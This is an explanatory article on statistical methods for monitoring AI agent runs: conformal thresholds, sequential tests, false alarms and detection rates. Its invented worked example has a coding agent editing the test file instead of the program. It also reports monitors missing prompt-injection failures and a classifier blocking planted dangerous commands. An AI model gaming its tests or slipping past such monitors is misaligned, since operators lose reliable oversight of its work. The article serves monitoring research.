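# Statistical guarantees for stopping or flagging AI agent runs: false alarms, missed failures and monitor quality

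## Agent runs, monitors and the two ways an alarm can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running a command or opening a web page, and using each result to choose the next action. Many attempts fail, and often nobody knows which ones until a test suite or a person checks the final result. A monitor is a second program that follows an attempt in progress and scores how badly it seems to be going. Statistical guarantees for monitoring are bounds on how often an alarm based on those scores will be wrong. They come from two branches of statistics, conformal calibration and sequential testing, and most of them limit one kind of mistake, raising the alarm on an attempt that would have succeeded.

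A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task (researchers also call it a trajectory, episode or rollout). It consists of steps, each an action together with the observation it produced, and ends in success or failure. After some or all of the steps, the monitor gives a score. A higher score means a more suspicious run, although several research groups use the opposite convention, so their scores need to be reversed. An alarm rule uses the scores so far to decide whether to raise the alarm or continue. The most common rule raises the alarm the first time a score reaches a fixed threshold.

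A monitor can be almost anything that produces a number. The easiest to set up is a judge model, a general-purpose language model prompted to estimate the chance of failure from the run so far. A process reward model is fine-tuned to rate whether each step in a chain of reasoning is correct. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) used one on mathematics problems. A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that takes the agent's internal activations as input, so it needs access to the model's internals. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used this approach. A trace classifier learns from records of finished runs and their outcomes. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained one and shows a failed twenty-step run in which the first alert came at step 13.

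### One run, from first score to alarm

This example is a ten-step coding run with invented events and scores. Its checking schedule comes from *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), where a small fine-tuned language model read the three latest steps of a coding run at steps 5, 8, 11 and so on.

The task is to repair a program that misreads dates. In its first four steps, the agent lists the files, finds the faulty function, reads it and edits it. At step 5 it runs the tests, and two of them fail. The monitor reads steps 3 to 5 and gives a score of 0.35, which is below the threshold of 0.70, so the run continues. At step 6 the agent undoes its edit, at step 7 it changes the test file instead of the program, and at step 8 it gets an import error. On its second check, the monitor reads steps 6 to 8 and gives a score of 0.81, which sets off the alarm.

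The operator chooses what the alarm triggers. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) mentions halting the model, calling in a stronger verifier and asking a human to review. If the alarm only flags the run, the agent continues through steps 9 and 10 and submits its repair, and the final tests show whether the alarm was right. If the alarm stops the run, the operator saves the resources those steps would have used but never learns whether the agent would have recovered.

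For that reason, researchers usually evaluate stopping rules by replaying finished runs with known outcomes and marking where the rule would have stopped them. Even then, each outcome reflects only the continuation that took place. Liang and colleagues caution that a failed run might have recovered had it continued differently.

In practice, some monitors stop runs and others flag them. OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents flags them. According to the trade news site SecurityBrief, the company used it for five months on tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts and went to safety and security staff for review. Many of these came from deliberate internal attack exercises.

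Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes something between flagging and stopping a run. In auto mode, a classifier checks potentially risky actions by Claude Code, the company's coding agent, before they run. The classifier is meant to detect dangerous actions rather than runs that will fail. A block cancels one action, and the agent then looks for another approach. The system involves a human only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which auto mode blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, while 1,053 paid testers who saw the same commands caught 13.6%.

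Ruan and colleagues treat a wrong stop as the critical error because it prevents the user from getting a result they would otherwise have had. A wrong flag only takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time.

### Two error rates, both for whole runs

Among runs that would succeed, the false-alarm rate is the share in which the alarm goes off at any step. The detection rate, also called power, recall or true positive rate, is the same share among failing runs. The missed-failure rate is one minus the detection rate.

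Suppose an agent makes 200 runs, of which 120 would succeed and 80 would fail, and the alarm goes off on 6 of the successes and 28 of the failures. The false-alarm rate is 6/120, or 5%. The detection rate is 28/80, or 35%, so the alarm misses 65% of the failures. The share of alarms that are wrong is a separate figure, 6/34 or 18%, and it depends on how common failure is. If only 100 of 2,000 runs would fail and the two rates stayed the same, the alarm would go off on 95 successful runs and 35 failing ones, and 73% of alarms would be wrong. Both cases meet a guarantee of a 5% false-alarm rate.

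Neither the false-alarm rate nor the missed-failure rate means much on its own. A rule that never raises an alarm has a false-alarm rate of zero, as Sadhuka and colleagues note, but it misses every failure. Liang and colleagues' rule came close to this on one benchmark of software repairs, where it wrongly stopped 1.0% of the successful runs and caught 5.0% of the failing ones. On a second benchmark, with the same agent and threshold, it wrongly stopped 27.8% of the successful runs and caught 43.5% of the failing ones.

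The words "at any step" matter in both definitions. A successful run has to pass every check without an alarm, so a small chance of a false alarm at each check adds up over the run. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the arithmetic. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, a successful run with ten checks has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or 0.599, of raising no alarm. The false-alarm rate for the run is therefore 40.1%, compared with 22.6% for five checks and 64.2% for twenty.

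Checks on the same run are rarely independent, since a run that looks odd at step 5 tends to look odd at step 6. The false alarm rate of each check therefore doesn't determine the rate for whole runs. If ten checks each flag 5% of successful runs, the whole-run rate can be anywhere from 5%, when they all flag the same runs, to 50%, when each flags different ones. Ruan and colleagues give a similar example with two checks that each pass 98% of successful runs. Together they pass 98% if they reject the same runs and 96% if they reject different ones.

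This is why the whole run has to be the unit. A run triggers an alarm exactly when its highest score crosses the threshold, so each run can be reduced to that one score, however its steps depend on each other.

Anthropic reports that its classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, measured on 10,000 real tool calls, and misses 17% of dangerous ones, measured on only 52 real cases. The company says the 0.4% rate would be a serious problem on long tasks if each wrong block ended the session. In that case, if errors were independent, about 33% of sessions with 100 harmless actions would end wrongly.

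The number of checks may also have contributed to the jump from 1.0% to 27.8% between the two software benchmarks, but probably less than the shift in successful runs' scores that Liang and colleagues also point to. Successful runs had a median of 13 steps on the first benchmark and 16 on the second, which means four checks instead of three, and one extra check hardly accounts for a jump of that size.

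Gao argues that if an operator lets an agent attempt a task several times and pays for review per task, false alarms have to be counted over all the attempts together rather than separately for each run.

### Ranking runs: the ROC curve and AUROC

Lowering the threshold can only add alarms, so it can reduce missed failures but can also increase false alarms. Raising it can do the reverse. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this tradeoff by plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. Suppose three failing runs have highest scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four successful runs have highest scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

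| Alarm if the highest score is at least | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.7 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 3 |
| 0.6 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| 0.3 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 3 |

AUROC is the area under this curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failing run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting half. The example has twelve such pairs. The failing run at 0.9 scores higher than all four successful runs, the one at 0.6 scores higher than three, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than two and ties with one. The AUROC is therefore 9.5 out of 12, or about 0.79. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use, so it does not determine the detection rate at any one of them.

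### Exchangeability

Rates measured on past runs can support a guarantee about the next run only under an assumption that connects them. The usual assumption is exchangeability, which means that reordering the runs does not change their joint distribution. For example, if nineteen past successful runs and a new run that will also succeed are exchangeable, and there is no tie for the highest score, then each run is equally likely to score highest, so the new run does so with probability 1 in 20. Guarantees for thresholds set from past runs rest on this kind of reasoning.

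Independent runs from one unchanging source are exchangeable. Runs on tasks drawn at random, without replacement, from a fixed list are also exchangeable, though not independent. Exchangeability fails if the past runs were short bug fixes and the new one is a week-long rewrite, or if the operator has since switched to a new version of the agent.

### Why a calibrated probability is not enough

Many monitors output something that looks like a probability. A monitor is calibrated if its probabilities match frequencies, so that 30% of the runs it rates 30% likely to fail do fail. Even with a calibrated monitor, raising the alarm only at 95% or more does not keep false alarms to 5%.

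If an agent fails on 30% of its tasks and a monitor gives every run a score of 0.30, the monitor is perfectly calibrated. A threshold of 0.30 flags every successful run, a threshold of 0.31 flags none, and no threshold gives a false alarm rate of 5%.

Calibration concerns the share of failures among runs with a given score, while the false-alarm rate concerns the share of high scores among successful runs. Converting one to the other requires knowing how often runs succeed and how the scores are distributed. Sadhuka and colleagues construct a case where the two differ widely. Restated in terms of failure, their calibrated monitor gives 99% of runs a failure probability of 99.5% and the remaining 1% a probability of 50%. An operator who wants at most 1% false alarms flags every run scored at 99% or above. Out of 200,000 runs, this rule flags 198,000, of which 990 would have succeeded. Of the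 2,000 runs it doesn't flag, 1,000 succeed. The rule therefore flags 990 of the 1,990 successful runs, a false-alarm rate of about 50%.

That example involves a single check. With many checks, the chance of a false alarm also compounds from step to step, even if the monitor is calibrated at each one. When Sadhuka and colleagues recalibrated real monitor scores and used the allowed error rate as the cut-off, the false alarm rate also exceeded the allowed rate.

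### Four positions

Everyone in this field wants few false alarms and many detections. The disagreement is over where to put the effort.

Schirmer and colleagues favour a simple method, which sets one threshold from past runs and applies it to the raw score at every step. In their experiments on mathematical reasoning and harmful conversations, this method was competitive with more elaborate ones and raised its alarms earlier.

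Sadhuka and colleagues use the whole history of scores because they think a threshold on the raw score leaves too much evidence unused. After each step, they estimate how much more likely the history so far is among failing runs than among successful ones, and they raise an alarm when this ratio is large enough. They report that this method detects more failures than thresholding the raw score at the same allowed false-alarm rate.

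The designers of both approaches mainly use them to protect successful runs. An operator who worries more about missed failures can instead calibrate on failing runs and bound the missed-failure rate. Schirmer and colleagues also did this. When they held misses low, false alarms rose, and they rose more for a model that solved 90% of its problems than for one that solved 26%.

The remaining position is that monitors should be improved before alarm rules. Gao tested a probe with an AUROC of 0.92. At a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it detected none of 38 cases in which an agent carried out an attacker's instructions. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* that high published AUROCs largely reflect differences in difficulty between tasks, and that early in a run most monitors barely distinguish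 successful from failed attempts at the same task. If they are right, an alarm can stay within its false-alarm bound and still catch hardly any of the failures an operator would want to interrupt.

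## Setting one threshold from past runs

The simplest way to limit false alarms uses only the successful calibration runs. Calibration runs are finished runs with known outcomes that were not used to train the monitor. The operator notes the highest score each successful run reached and chooses a threshold that few of those scores exceed. In use, the alarm goes off the first time a score rises above the threshold.

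This method works with any monitor that outputs a number, and its bound holds even if the monitor is poor. Schirmer and colleagues point out that it adds almost no computation, because it doesn't fit another model to the scores, and that the calibration runs don't have to cover every run length well. It also uses all of the calibration runs to set the threshold, whereas the method of Sadhuka and colleagues needs some of them to learn how to combine the scores. The threshold is easy to explain to a reviewer, for example as the score that only four of the last 99 successful runs ever exceeded.

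### One number per run

Reducing each run to its highest score also means the operator doesn't need to know in advance how many steps a new run will take. A successful run with scores of 0.10, 0.22, 0.41 and 0.35 becomes the single number 0.41, and a run with sixty scores also becomes one number. The operator only has to control the chance that the highest score exceeds the threshold.

An alternative is to set a separate threshold for each check and divide the allowed false-alarm rate among them. With ten checks and a 5% allowance, each check gets 0.5%. A threshold that strict needs at least 199 successful calibration runs, by the argument below, while a 5% threshold on the highest score needs 19. Dividing the allowance also requires setting a maximum number of checks before the run starts.

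The calibration runs must have run to the end, with the monitor only recording scores. If an earlier alarm cut runs short, their later scores are missing. The monitor must also score runs at the same points during calibration as in use. If it scores every third step during calibration but every step in use, new runs get more chances to reach a high score.

### The rank argument

Suppose an operator has n successful calibration runs and a new run that will also succeed, and no two of these n + 1 runs have the same highest score. If the runs are exchangeable, the new run is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in a ranking by highest score. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) uses this reasoning in one of its proofs of the standard conformal guarantee.

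Now set the threshold at the (k + 1)-th highest calibration score, so that k calibration runs score above it. The new run exceeds the threshold exactly when no more than k calibration runs score higher than the new run, which puts it among the top k + 1 of the n + 1 runs. The probability of a false alarm is therefore

(k + 1) / (n + 1).

To keep the false alarm rate at or below α, the operator chooses the lowest threshold for which this fraction is at most α. With 99 successful runs and α = 5%, (k + 1)/100 must be at most 0.05, so k = 4. The threshold is then the fifth-highest calibration score, and a new successful run has exactly a 5% chance of setting off the alarm.

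The ones added in the formula account for the new run. Without them, the operator would pick the lowest threshold that flags at most 5% of the calibration runs, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates call the plug-in method. With 20 successful runs, that method allows one false alarm among the calibration runs, and the average false-alarm rate on new runs is 2/21, or 9.5%. The corrected formula allows none, which lowers the average rate to 1/21, or 4.8%. With fewer than 19 successful runs, even the highest calibration score is too low a threshold for a 5% guarantee.

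The operator can use the same argument to measure how unusual a run looks after each step. The operator counts the calibration runs whose highest score is at least as high as the new run's highest so far, adds one, and divides by n + 1. The result is a conformal p-value. If two of 99 successful calibration runs ever scored as high as the current run has so far, the p-value is 3/100. The p-value never rises as the run continues, and the alarm goes off when it falls to α or below.

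The argument fails if the monitor was trained on the calibration runs. A monitor tends to give low scores to successful runs it was trained on, so a new successful run would be more likely to rank near the top. The monitor therefore has to be trained on other runs.

### Conformal risk control for false alarms

The formula is a special case of conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and others introduced in 2022. The method starts with a loss between 0 and 1 that can't increase as the threshold becomes more conservative. It selects the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

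n/(n + 1) × (average loss on the calibration runs) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The second term is the new run's contribution if its loss is the worst possible. Here the loss is 1 if the alarm goes off at any step of a successful run and 0 otherwise, so the average loss is k/n and the left side becomes (k + 1)/(n + 1).

The method also needs a fallback that always meets the target, such as an infinite threshold. *NL2RCtrl* (Bayat and Jungers, 2026) uses the same fallback in a system that turns written requirements into control software. If no setting satisfies the bound, the system never issues a controller.

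Because k must be a whole number, the average false-alarm rate can fall below the 5% allowed. With 98 successful runs, the formula permits three false alarms and the average rate is 4/99, or 4.0%. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a construction that improves any valid method of this kind and assumes only exchangeability. With 99 runs and no ties, the average rate is exactly 5%, so no method can lower the threshold further without exceeding that limit.

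In these formulas, n counts only successful runs, and failed runs don't affect the threshold. The weaker of the two models that Schirmer and colleagues tested on mathematics succeeded on 26% of its tasks. At that rate, it takes about 381 finished runs to collect 99 successes. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks needs 110.

Putting all 381 runs into the formula would be an error. The condition (k + 1)/382 ≤ 0.05 would permit 18 false alarms, all of them on the 99 successful runs, so the average false-alarm rate would be 19/100, almost four times the intended limit.

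### An average over calibration sets

The 5% false-alarm rate in the example is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new runs. An operator has only one calibration set, and the true false-alarm rate of the resulting threshold may be higher or lower than 5%.

If the runs are independent and the scores are continuous, the threshold's true false-alarm rate follows a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution. For each calibration run, some share of all possible successful runs would score higher. These n shares behave like independent random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The threshold is the (k + 1)-th highest calibration score, so its true false-alarm rate is the (k + 1)-th smallest share, which has this Beta distribution.

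With 99 successful runs and four permitted false alarms, the true false-alarm rate follows a Beta(5, 95) distribution. Its mean is 5%, but the true rate exceeds 5% in about 45% of calibration sets and exceeds 9% in about one in twenty. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the standard guarantee controls only the mean, not the tail, which determines how often an operator gets an unlucky calibration set.

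In a simulation in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) drew 1,000 data sets of 1,000 points each, with half the points on average from the class they wanted to protect. In each data set they chose the lowest threshold with an observed error rate of at most 5% on that class. The true error rate was below 5% in only about half of the data sets, and cross-validation did no better. The correction for the new run would hardly have helped, since with 500 protected points it permits 24 errors instead of 25.

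With more calibration runs, the true coverage varies less around its target. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) reports that 1,000 calibration points typically give a true coverage between 88% and 92% when the target is 90% (α = 10%). *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) calculates how many points are needed to stay within a chosen distance of the target with a chosen probability. By a normal approximation, it takes about 1,800 successful runs to keep the false-alarm rate within one percentage point of a 5% target in 95% of calibration sets.

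The bound is also an average over tasks. In one of Gao's tests, on the prompt-injection benchmark AgentDojo, a monitor that read the visible text raised false alarms in 2 of 75 cases, or 2.7%. Both were in tasks that used the messaging service Slack, where the rate was 14.3%. These counts are small, but the overall rate would not reassure users who work mainly in Slack.

### A guarantee for nearly every calibration set

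A stricter guarantee requires the true false-alarm rate to be at most α for all but a fraction δ of possible calibration sets, so the chance of drawing an unlucky set is at most δ.

To derive it, let q be the score that a share α of all successful runs exceed. A threshold below q is too low, because more than α of successful runs would set off the alarm. If the threshold is the (k + 1)-th highest calibration score, it falls below q only when k or fewer calibration runs score above q. Each run does so with probability α, so for independent runs the number above q follows a binomial distribution. The chance of an unlucky calibration set is

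P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ k).

The operator picks the largest k for which this probability is at most δ. With 99 successful runs and α = δ = 5%, the probability is 0.6% for k = 0, 3.9% for k = 1 and 12.2% for k = 2. The rule therefore permits one false alarm, compared with four under the average guarantee, so the threshold is the second-highest score. The average false-alarm rate falls to 2%.

Tong and colleagues used this calculation to set thresholds for ordinary classifiers. Sadhuka and colleagues applied it to the highest value a monitor reaches during a run, so it covers runs of any length. They used it for both raw scores and their own accumulated measure of evidence.

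The highest calibration score is the most conservative threshold the data can supply. If it doesn't meet the requirement, no lower score will, as *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes. It meets the requirement when (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, which gives a minimum of

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

At δ = 5%, a finite threshold requires at least 29 successful runs for α = 10%, 59 for α = 5% and 299 for α = 1%. With exactly the minimum number, the rule allows no false alarms among the calibration runs. The next table compares the two guarantees at α = 5%, with δ = 5% for the stricter one.

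| Successful calibration runs | False alarms permitted, average guarantee | False alarms permitted, high-probability guarantee | Average false-alarm rate under the high-probability guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | No finite threshold | 0% |
| 59 | 2 | 0 | 1.7% |
| 99 | 4 | 1 | 2.0% |
| 372 | 17 | 11 | 3.2% |
| 1,000 | 49 | 38 | 3.9% |

With few runs, the stricter guarantee uses less than half of the allowed false-alarm rate. The gap shrinks as calibration runs accumulate.

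Schirmer and colleagues get the same kind of guarantee from the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound. For each possible threshold, they calculate an upper limit on the true false-alarm rate that holds with probability 1 − δ, then choose the most sensitive threshold whose limit is at most α. This bound also handles losses between 0 and 1, but it is looser than the binomial calculation when each run either triggers a false alarm or doesn't. With 99 successful runs and α = δ = 5%, it allows no false alarms, while the binomial calculation allows one.

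A high-probability guarantee also implies an average one. Sadhuka and colleagues show that the average false-alarm rate is at most α + δ. In their experiments, they assign nine tenths of the target to α and one tenth to δ. For a 5% target, α is 4.5% and δ is 0.5%, which requires at least 116 successful runs. An operator who only wants to keep the average below 5% can use conformal risk control with 19 successful runs.

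The choice between the average guarantee and the stricter one depends partly on how long a threshold stays in use. If an operator recalibrates every week on fresh runs, good and bad calibration sets even out, so the average guarantee may be enough. An operator who calibrates once and then monitors 100,000 successful runs depends on a single calibration set. If the resulting threshold has a true false-alarm rate of 9%, it produces 9,000 false alarms instead of the expected 5,000. Schirmer and colleagues recommend the stricter guarantee when a violation has serious consequences and there are enough calibration runs.

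The stricter guarantee also needs a stronger assumption, that the runs are independent, because the binomial formula multiplies the probabilities of separate runs. The rank argument needs only exchangeable runs, but Gao states that exchangeability alone isn't sufficient for the stricter guarantee.

### When the data support no threshold

Gao's audit of ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark for web agents, had too few calibration runs. The audit used a probe that read an agent's activations before each browser action and predicted whether the task would fail. The probe ranked cases fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.874, but Gao had only 23 independent units for calibration, fewer than the 29 required at α = 10% or the 59 required at α = 5%.

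The rule therefore set every threshold to infinity and raised no alarms. Gao reports this as abstention and leaves the false-alarm and detection rates blank, rather than reporting a false-alarm rate of zero.

Conformal risk control at α = 5% would have given a finite threshold with the same 23 units, equal to the highest of their scores. The true false-alarm rate would have averaged 1/24, or 4.2%, across calibration sets, but it would have exceeded 5% in about 31% of them. The 23 units are enough only if the operator can accept that risk.

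The test set had 173 valid runs and 2,237 scored moments before an action, but few independent units. Gao counted each task template, which covers several related runs, as one unit, and only 28 templates in the test set could be used to measure false alarms.

### Repeated attempts at the same task

Counting templates instead of runs makes sense because repeated attempts at one task tend to get similar scores. In an extreme case, an operator has 100 successful runs, made up of ten attempts at each of ten tasks, and every attempt at a given task has the same highest score. The formula for 100 runs permits four false alarms at α = 5%, so the threshold is the fifth-highest score. The ten highest scores all come from one task, so the threshold equals that task's score.

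A successful run on a new task exceeds that threshold with probability 1/11, or 9.1%, because there are effectively only ten calibration units. The high-probability rule does worse. It would set the same threshold, and the true rate would exceed 5% in 60% of calibration sets, when the guarantee allows this in at most 5% of them. Real attempts vary more than in this example, so the error would usually be smaller, but the formula can't be used to calculate how much smaller.

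One remedy is to keep only one attempt per task, which reduces n. Gao tried this on AgentDojo with ten random seeds, and six of the seeds left too few units for a finite threshold at α = 5%.

Another option is to combine the attempts at each task. Gao takes the highest score among all the successful attempts at a task, which bounds the chance that any of them sets off a false alarm. Bayat and Jungers, who work with groups of requirements that have the same meaning, average the loss within each group and treat the group as one unit. Applied to agent runs, their method would bound the false-alarm rate for one successful attempt picked at random from a new task. Each task would count equally, however many times the agent had solved it.

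### Tied scores

The rank argument assumed that no two runs had the same highest score, but judge models often produce ties because they tend to give round numbers.

Suppose a monitor gives only scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and 10% of successful runs reach 0.9. Among 99 successful calibration runs, about ten will have a highest score of 0.9, so the fifth-highest of these 99 scores is also 0.9. If the alarm goes off at scores of 0.9 or more, the false-alarm rate is 10%, twice the 5% limit. Setting it to go off only above 0.9 satisfies the bound, but then the monitor never raises an alarm.

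For this reason, a valid rule must raise the alarm only when a score is strictly above the threshold. Ties then make the rule more cautious without breaking the guarantee. Gao's code originally also raised the alarm when a score equaled the threshold. Gao's correction changed no test decisions, because no test score equaled a threshold.

An operator can recover the lost sensitivity by drawing one small random number for each run and using it to break ties, during calibration and afterwards. In the example, about half of the successful runs that reach 0.9 would then set off the alarm, bringing the false-alarm rate back to about 5%. But two runs with identical scores can then get different decisions. A monitor with finer scores avoids this problem.

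### Scores that change with the step number

A single threshold treats a score of 0.6 the same at step 2 and at step 40. Schirmer and colleagues list this as a limitation, since a monitor's scores may depend systematically on how far the run has progressed. If successful runs often look suspicious in their first few steps, before the agent has understood the task, those steps will push the threshold up for the whole run. A score of 0.6 late in a run could then fail to set off the alarm, even if it is a clear sign of trouble.

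The operator can adjust for this without losing the guarantee. For example, the operator can estimate the typical score at each step from a separate set of runs, and the monitor can subtract it before taking the highest value. Sadhuka and colleagues prove their high-probability bound for any fixed way of turning the scores so far into a number, so it covers this adjustment and more complex ones that use the whole history.

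## Accumulating evidence during a run with sequential tests

A threshold on the highest score treats a run with one bad moment like a run that looked bad throughout. Suppose a monitor gives only two scores, high and low, and the scores at different steps are independent. Successful runs get a high score at 20% of their steps and failing runs at 60%. Over ten steps, 89% of successful runs and nearly all failing runs get at least one high score, so the highest score barely distinguishes them. If the operator flags a random share of the runs with a high score, so that false alarms stay at 5% of successful runs, the alarm catches only 5.6% of failing runs. An alarm that goes off at the fifth high score catches 83% of failing runs and flags only 3.3% of successful ones.

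Both rules use the same monitor, so the whole improvement comes from using earlier scores. The gain depends on each step adding new information. If every score repeated the first, the full history would be no more informative than a single score.

Sequential tests generalise this kind of counting. They weight each score by how much more common it is in failing runs than in successful ones, and they can be checked after every step.

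### Wald's test and its two boundaries

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, decides between two hypotheses while the data are arriving. Here the hypotheses are that the run will fail and that it will succeed. The evidence starts at 1. After each step, the test multiplies the evidence by the ratio of the new score's probability in failing runs to its probability in successful runs. In the example, a high score multiplies the evidence by 0.6/0.2 = 3 and a low score multiplies it by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

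The test stops when the evidence reaches one of two boundaries:

- at A = (1 − β)/α or above, it decides that the run will fail;
- at B = β/(1 − α) or below, it decides that the run will succeed.

With an allowed false-alarm rate α of 5% and an allowed missed-failure rate β of 20%, the boundaries are 16 and 0.21.

These values come from assuming that the evidence always lands exactly on a boundary. Any sequence of scores that takes it to A is then A times as likely in failing runs as in successful ones. Adding up all such sequences gives a detection rate that is A times the false-alarm rate. Similarly, the missed-failure rate is B times the share of successful runs that end at the lower boundary. If every run reaches a boundary, the only solution to these two equations is a false-alarm rate of α and a missed-failure rate of β.

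The evidence usually jumps past a boundary, for example from 9 to 27, so the boundaries are approximate. One of the two error rates can then exceed its target, though usually not by much when the targets are small, according to *Exact boundaries in sequential testing for phase-type distributions* (2013).

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that, for independent observations from one of two known distributions, no test with error rates at least as low as this test's needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) restates this result and calculates how much the overshoot matters.

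Wald's test controls both errors only if it continues until the evidence reaches a boundary. *Optimal curtailed designs for single arm phase II clinical trials* (2019) describes it as a design with no maximum sample size. A clinical trial can sometimes recruit another patient, but an agent's run ends when the agent submits its answer, and the monitor can't get more steps after that.

*Sequential Analysis Techniques for Correlation Studies in Particle Astronomy* (2007) deals with the same problem in a search for the sources of particles from space. If the test has to end early, its method is to accept whichever hypothesis has more support at that point, which changes both error rates. An operator monitoring agents would more naturally leave undecided runs unflagged. Ending early then can't add false alarms, but every failing run that is still undecided when it ends becomes a missed failure.

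Operators also have a reason to drop the lower boundary, since it would let the monitor stop checking a run that looks good but might still go wrong later. Without it, the upper boundary of 16 no longer guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 5%. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)* (2026) gives the limit on the false alarm rate with only an upper boundary as α/(1 − β), which is 6.25% here. Raising the upper boundary to 1/α, or 20, restores the 5% limit.

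### Test martingales, e-processes and Ville's inequality

A test martingale is a running measure of evidence that starts at 1 and never becomes negative. If the hypothesis being tested is true (here, that the run will succeed), the measure's expected value after the next step equals its current value, whatever has happened so far. The evidence in the two-score example is a test martingale because each step of a successful run multiplies it by 3 with probability 0.2 and by 0.5 with probability 0.8, and 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.

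The accumulated evidence against success behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets at fair odds. If the run is successful, no betting strategy makes money on average, so a large fortune is evidence against success. *Safe Testing* (2019) points out that Wald's ratio has this property under one hypothesis and its inverse has it under the other.

An e-process is a non-negative process that stays at or below some test martingale, so its expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time, even if the decision to stop depends on the scores.

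Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, limits the chance that such a process M ever becomes large:

P(Mₜ ≥ 1/α at any step t) ≤ α.

To prove this, we freeze each successful run's evidence when it first reaches 1/α, or at step t if it hasn't reached 1/α by then. If a run ends before step t without reaching 1/α, we count its evidence as zero. Freezing a fair game doesn't change its expected value, and replacing some values with zero can't raise it, so the expected value is at most 1. Let P be the share of successful runs whose evidence reaches 1/α by step t. These runs contribute at least P/α to the expected value, and the others contribute zero or more, so P/α ≤ 1 and therefore P ≤ α. This holds for every t, so it holds for runs of any length.

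The inequality covers the whole run, so the operator can check after every step without dividing α among the checks or knowing how many there will be. The operator also needs no calibration runs if the probabilities behind the evidence are exactly right.

For a limit of 5%, the alarm threshold is 1/0.05 = 20. Suppose the first three steps of a run have ratios of 2, 3 and 4. The evidence is 2 after the first step, 6 after the second and 24 after the third, so the alarm goes off at step 3. No single ratio would have set off the alarm. If the third ratio had been 0.5, the evidence would have fallen to 3 and the run would have continued.

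Evidence of 24 means that these scores are 24 times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one, not that the odds of failure are 24 to 1. If only 10% of runs fail, the odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to 24 to 9, which is a 73% chance of failure.

### How e-valuator measures evidence

Sadhuka and colleagues built their method, e-valuator, on this theory. Their measure of evidence after step t is the likelihood ratio of the whole score history:

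Mₜ = p_fail(s₁, …, sₜ) / p_success(s₁, …, sₜ).

The likelihood ratio doesn't assume that steps are independent. If high scores tend to come in streaks even in successful runs, the second high score in a row adds less evidence than the first. The ratio is still a test martingale. Given the scores so far, each possible next score multiplies the ratio by that score's probability in failing runs divided by its probability in successful runs. Averaging this factor over successful runs cancels the denominator and leaves the sum of the probabilities in failing runs, which is 1.

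Sadhuka and colleagues chose this ratio because it is log-optimal, meaning that among all e-processes, it has the highest expected logarithm in failing runs at any stopping time. The logarithm is a natural measure because it turns evidence that multiplies from step to step into a sum.

*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives a short proof that, for evidence measured at one point, no other valid measure E has a higher average logarithm over failing runs than M. The average of E/M over failing runs equals the average of E over successful runs, because dividing by M converts the probabilities for failing runs into those for successful runs. That average is at most 1. Since the logarithm is concave, the average of log(E/M) over failing runs is at most log 1, which is zero.

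This result concerns how fast evidence grows, not how many failing runs set off the alarm before they end. In the two-score example, raising the alarm when the evidence reaches 20 catches 72% of failing runs within ten steps, with 2.6% false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 13 increases these figures to 77% and 4.2%. Raising the alarm at the fifth high score instead does better than the threshold of 13 on both measures, with 83% caught and 3.3% false alarms, because five is a good cut-off for runs of exactly ten steps. But that rule can't raise an alarm before step 5, whereas three high scores in a row at the start bring the evidence to 27 at step 3, which is above both thresholds.

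Nobody knows the two distributions of score histories, so e-valuator estimates their ratio. It does this with a classifier that predicts success or failure from the scores so far. By Bayes' rule,

Mₜ = [P(failure given the scores) / P(success given the scores)] × [share of successes / share of failures].

For example, if the classifier gives a 75% chance of failure after step 4 and the agent fails on 40% of its tasks, the estimated evidence is (0.75/0.25) × (0.6/0.4) = 4.5.

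The procedure has four stages:

1. Split the calibration runs into two halves at random.
2. On the first half, train a separate classifier for each step, using only runs that lasted that long. Sadhuka and colleagues used logistic regression.
3. Convert each classifier's prediction into evidence with the formula above. For steps beyond the last one at which the training runs include both outcomes, reuse the last classifier.
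4. On the second half, find the highest evidence that each successful run reached, and set the alarm threshold from these values.

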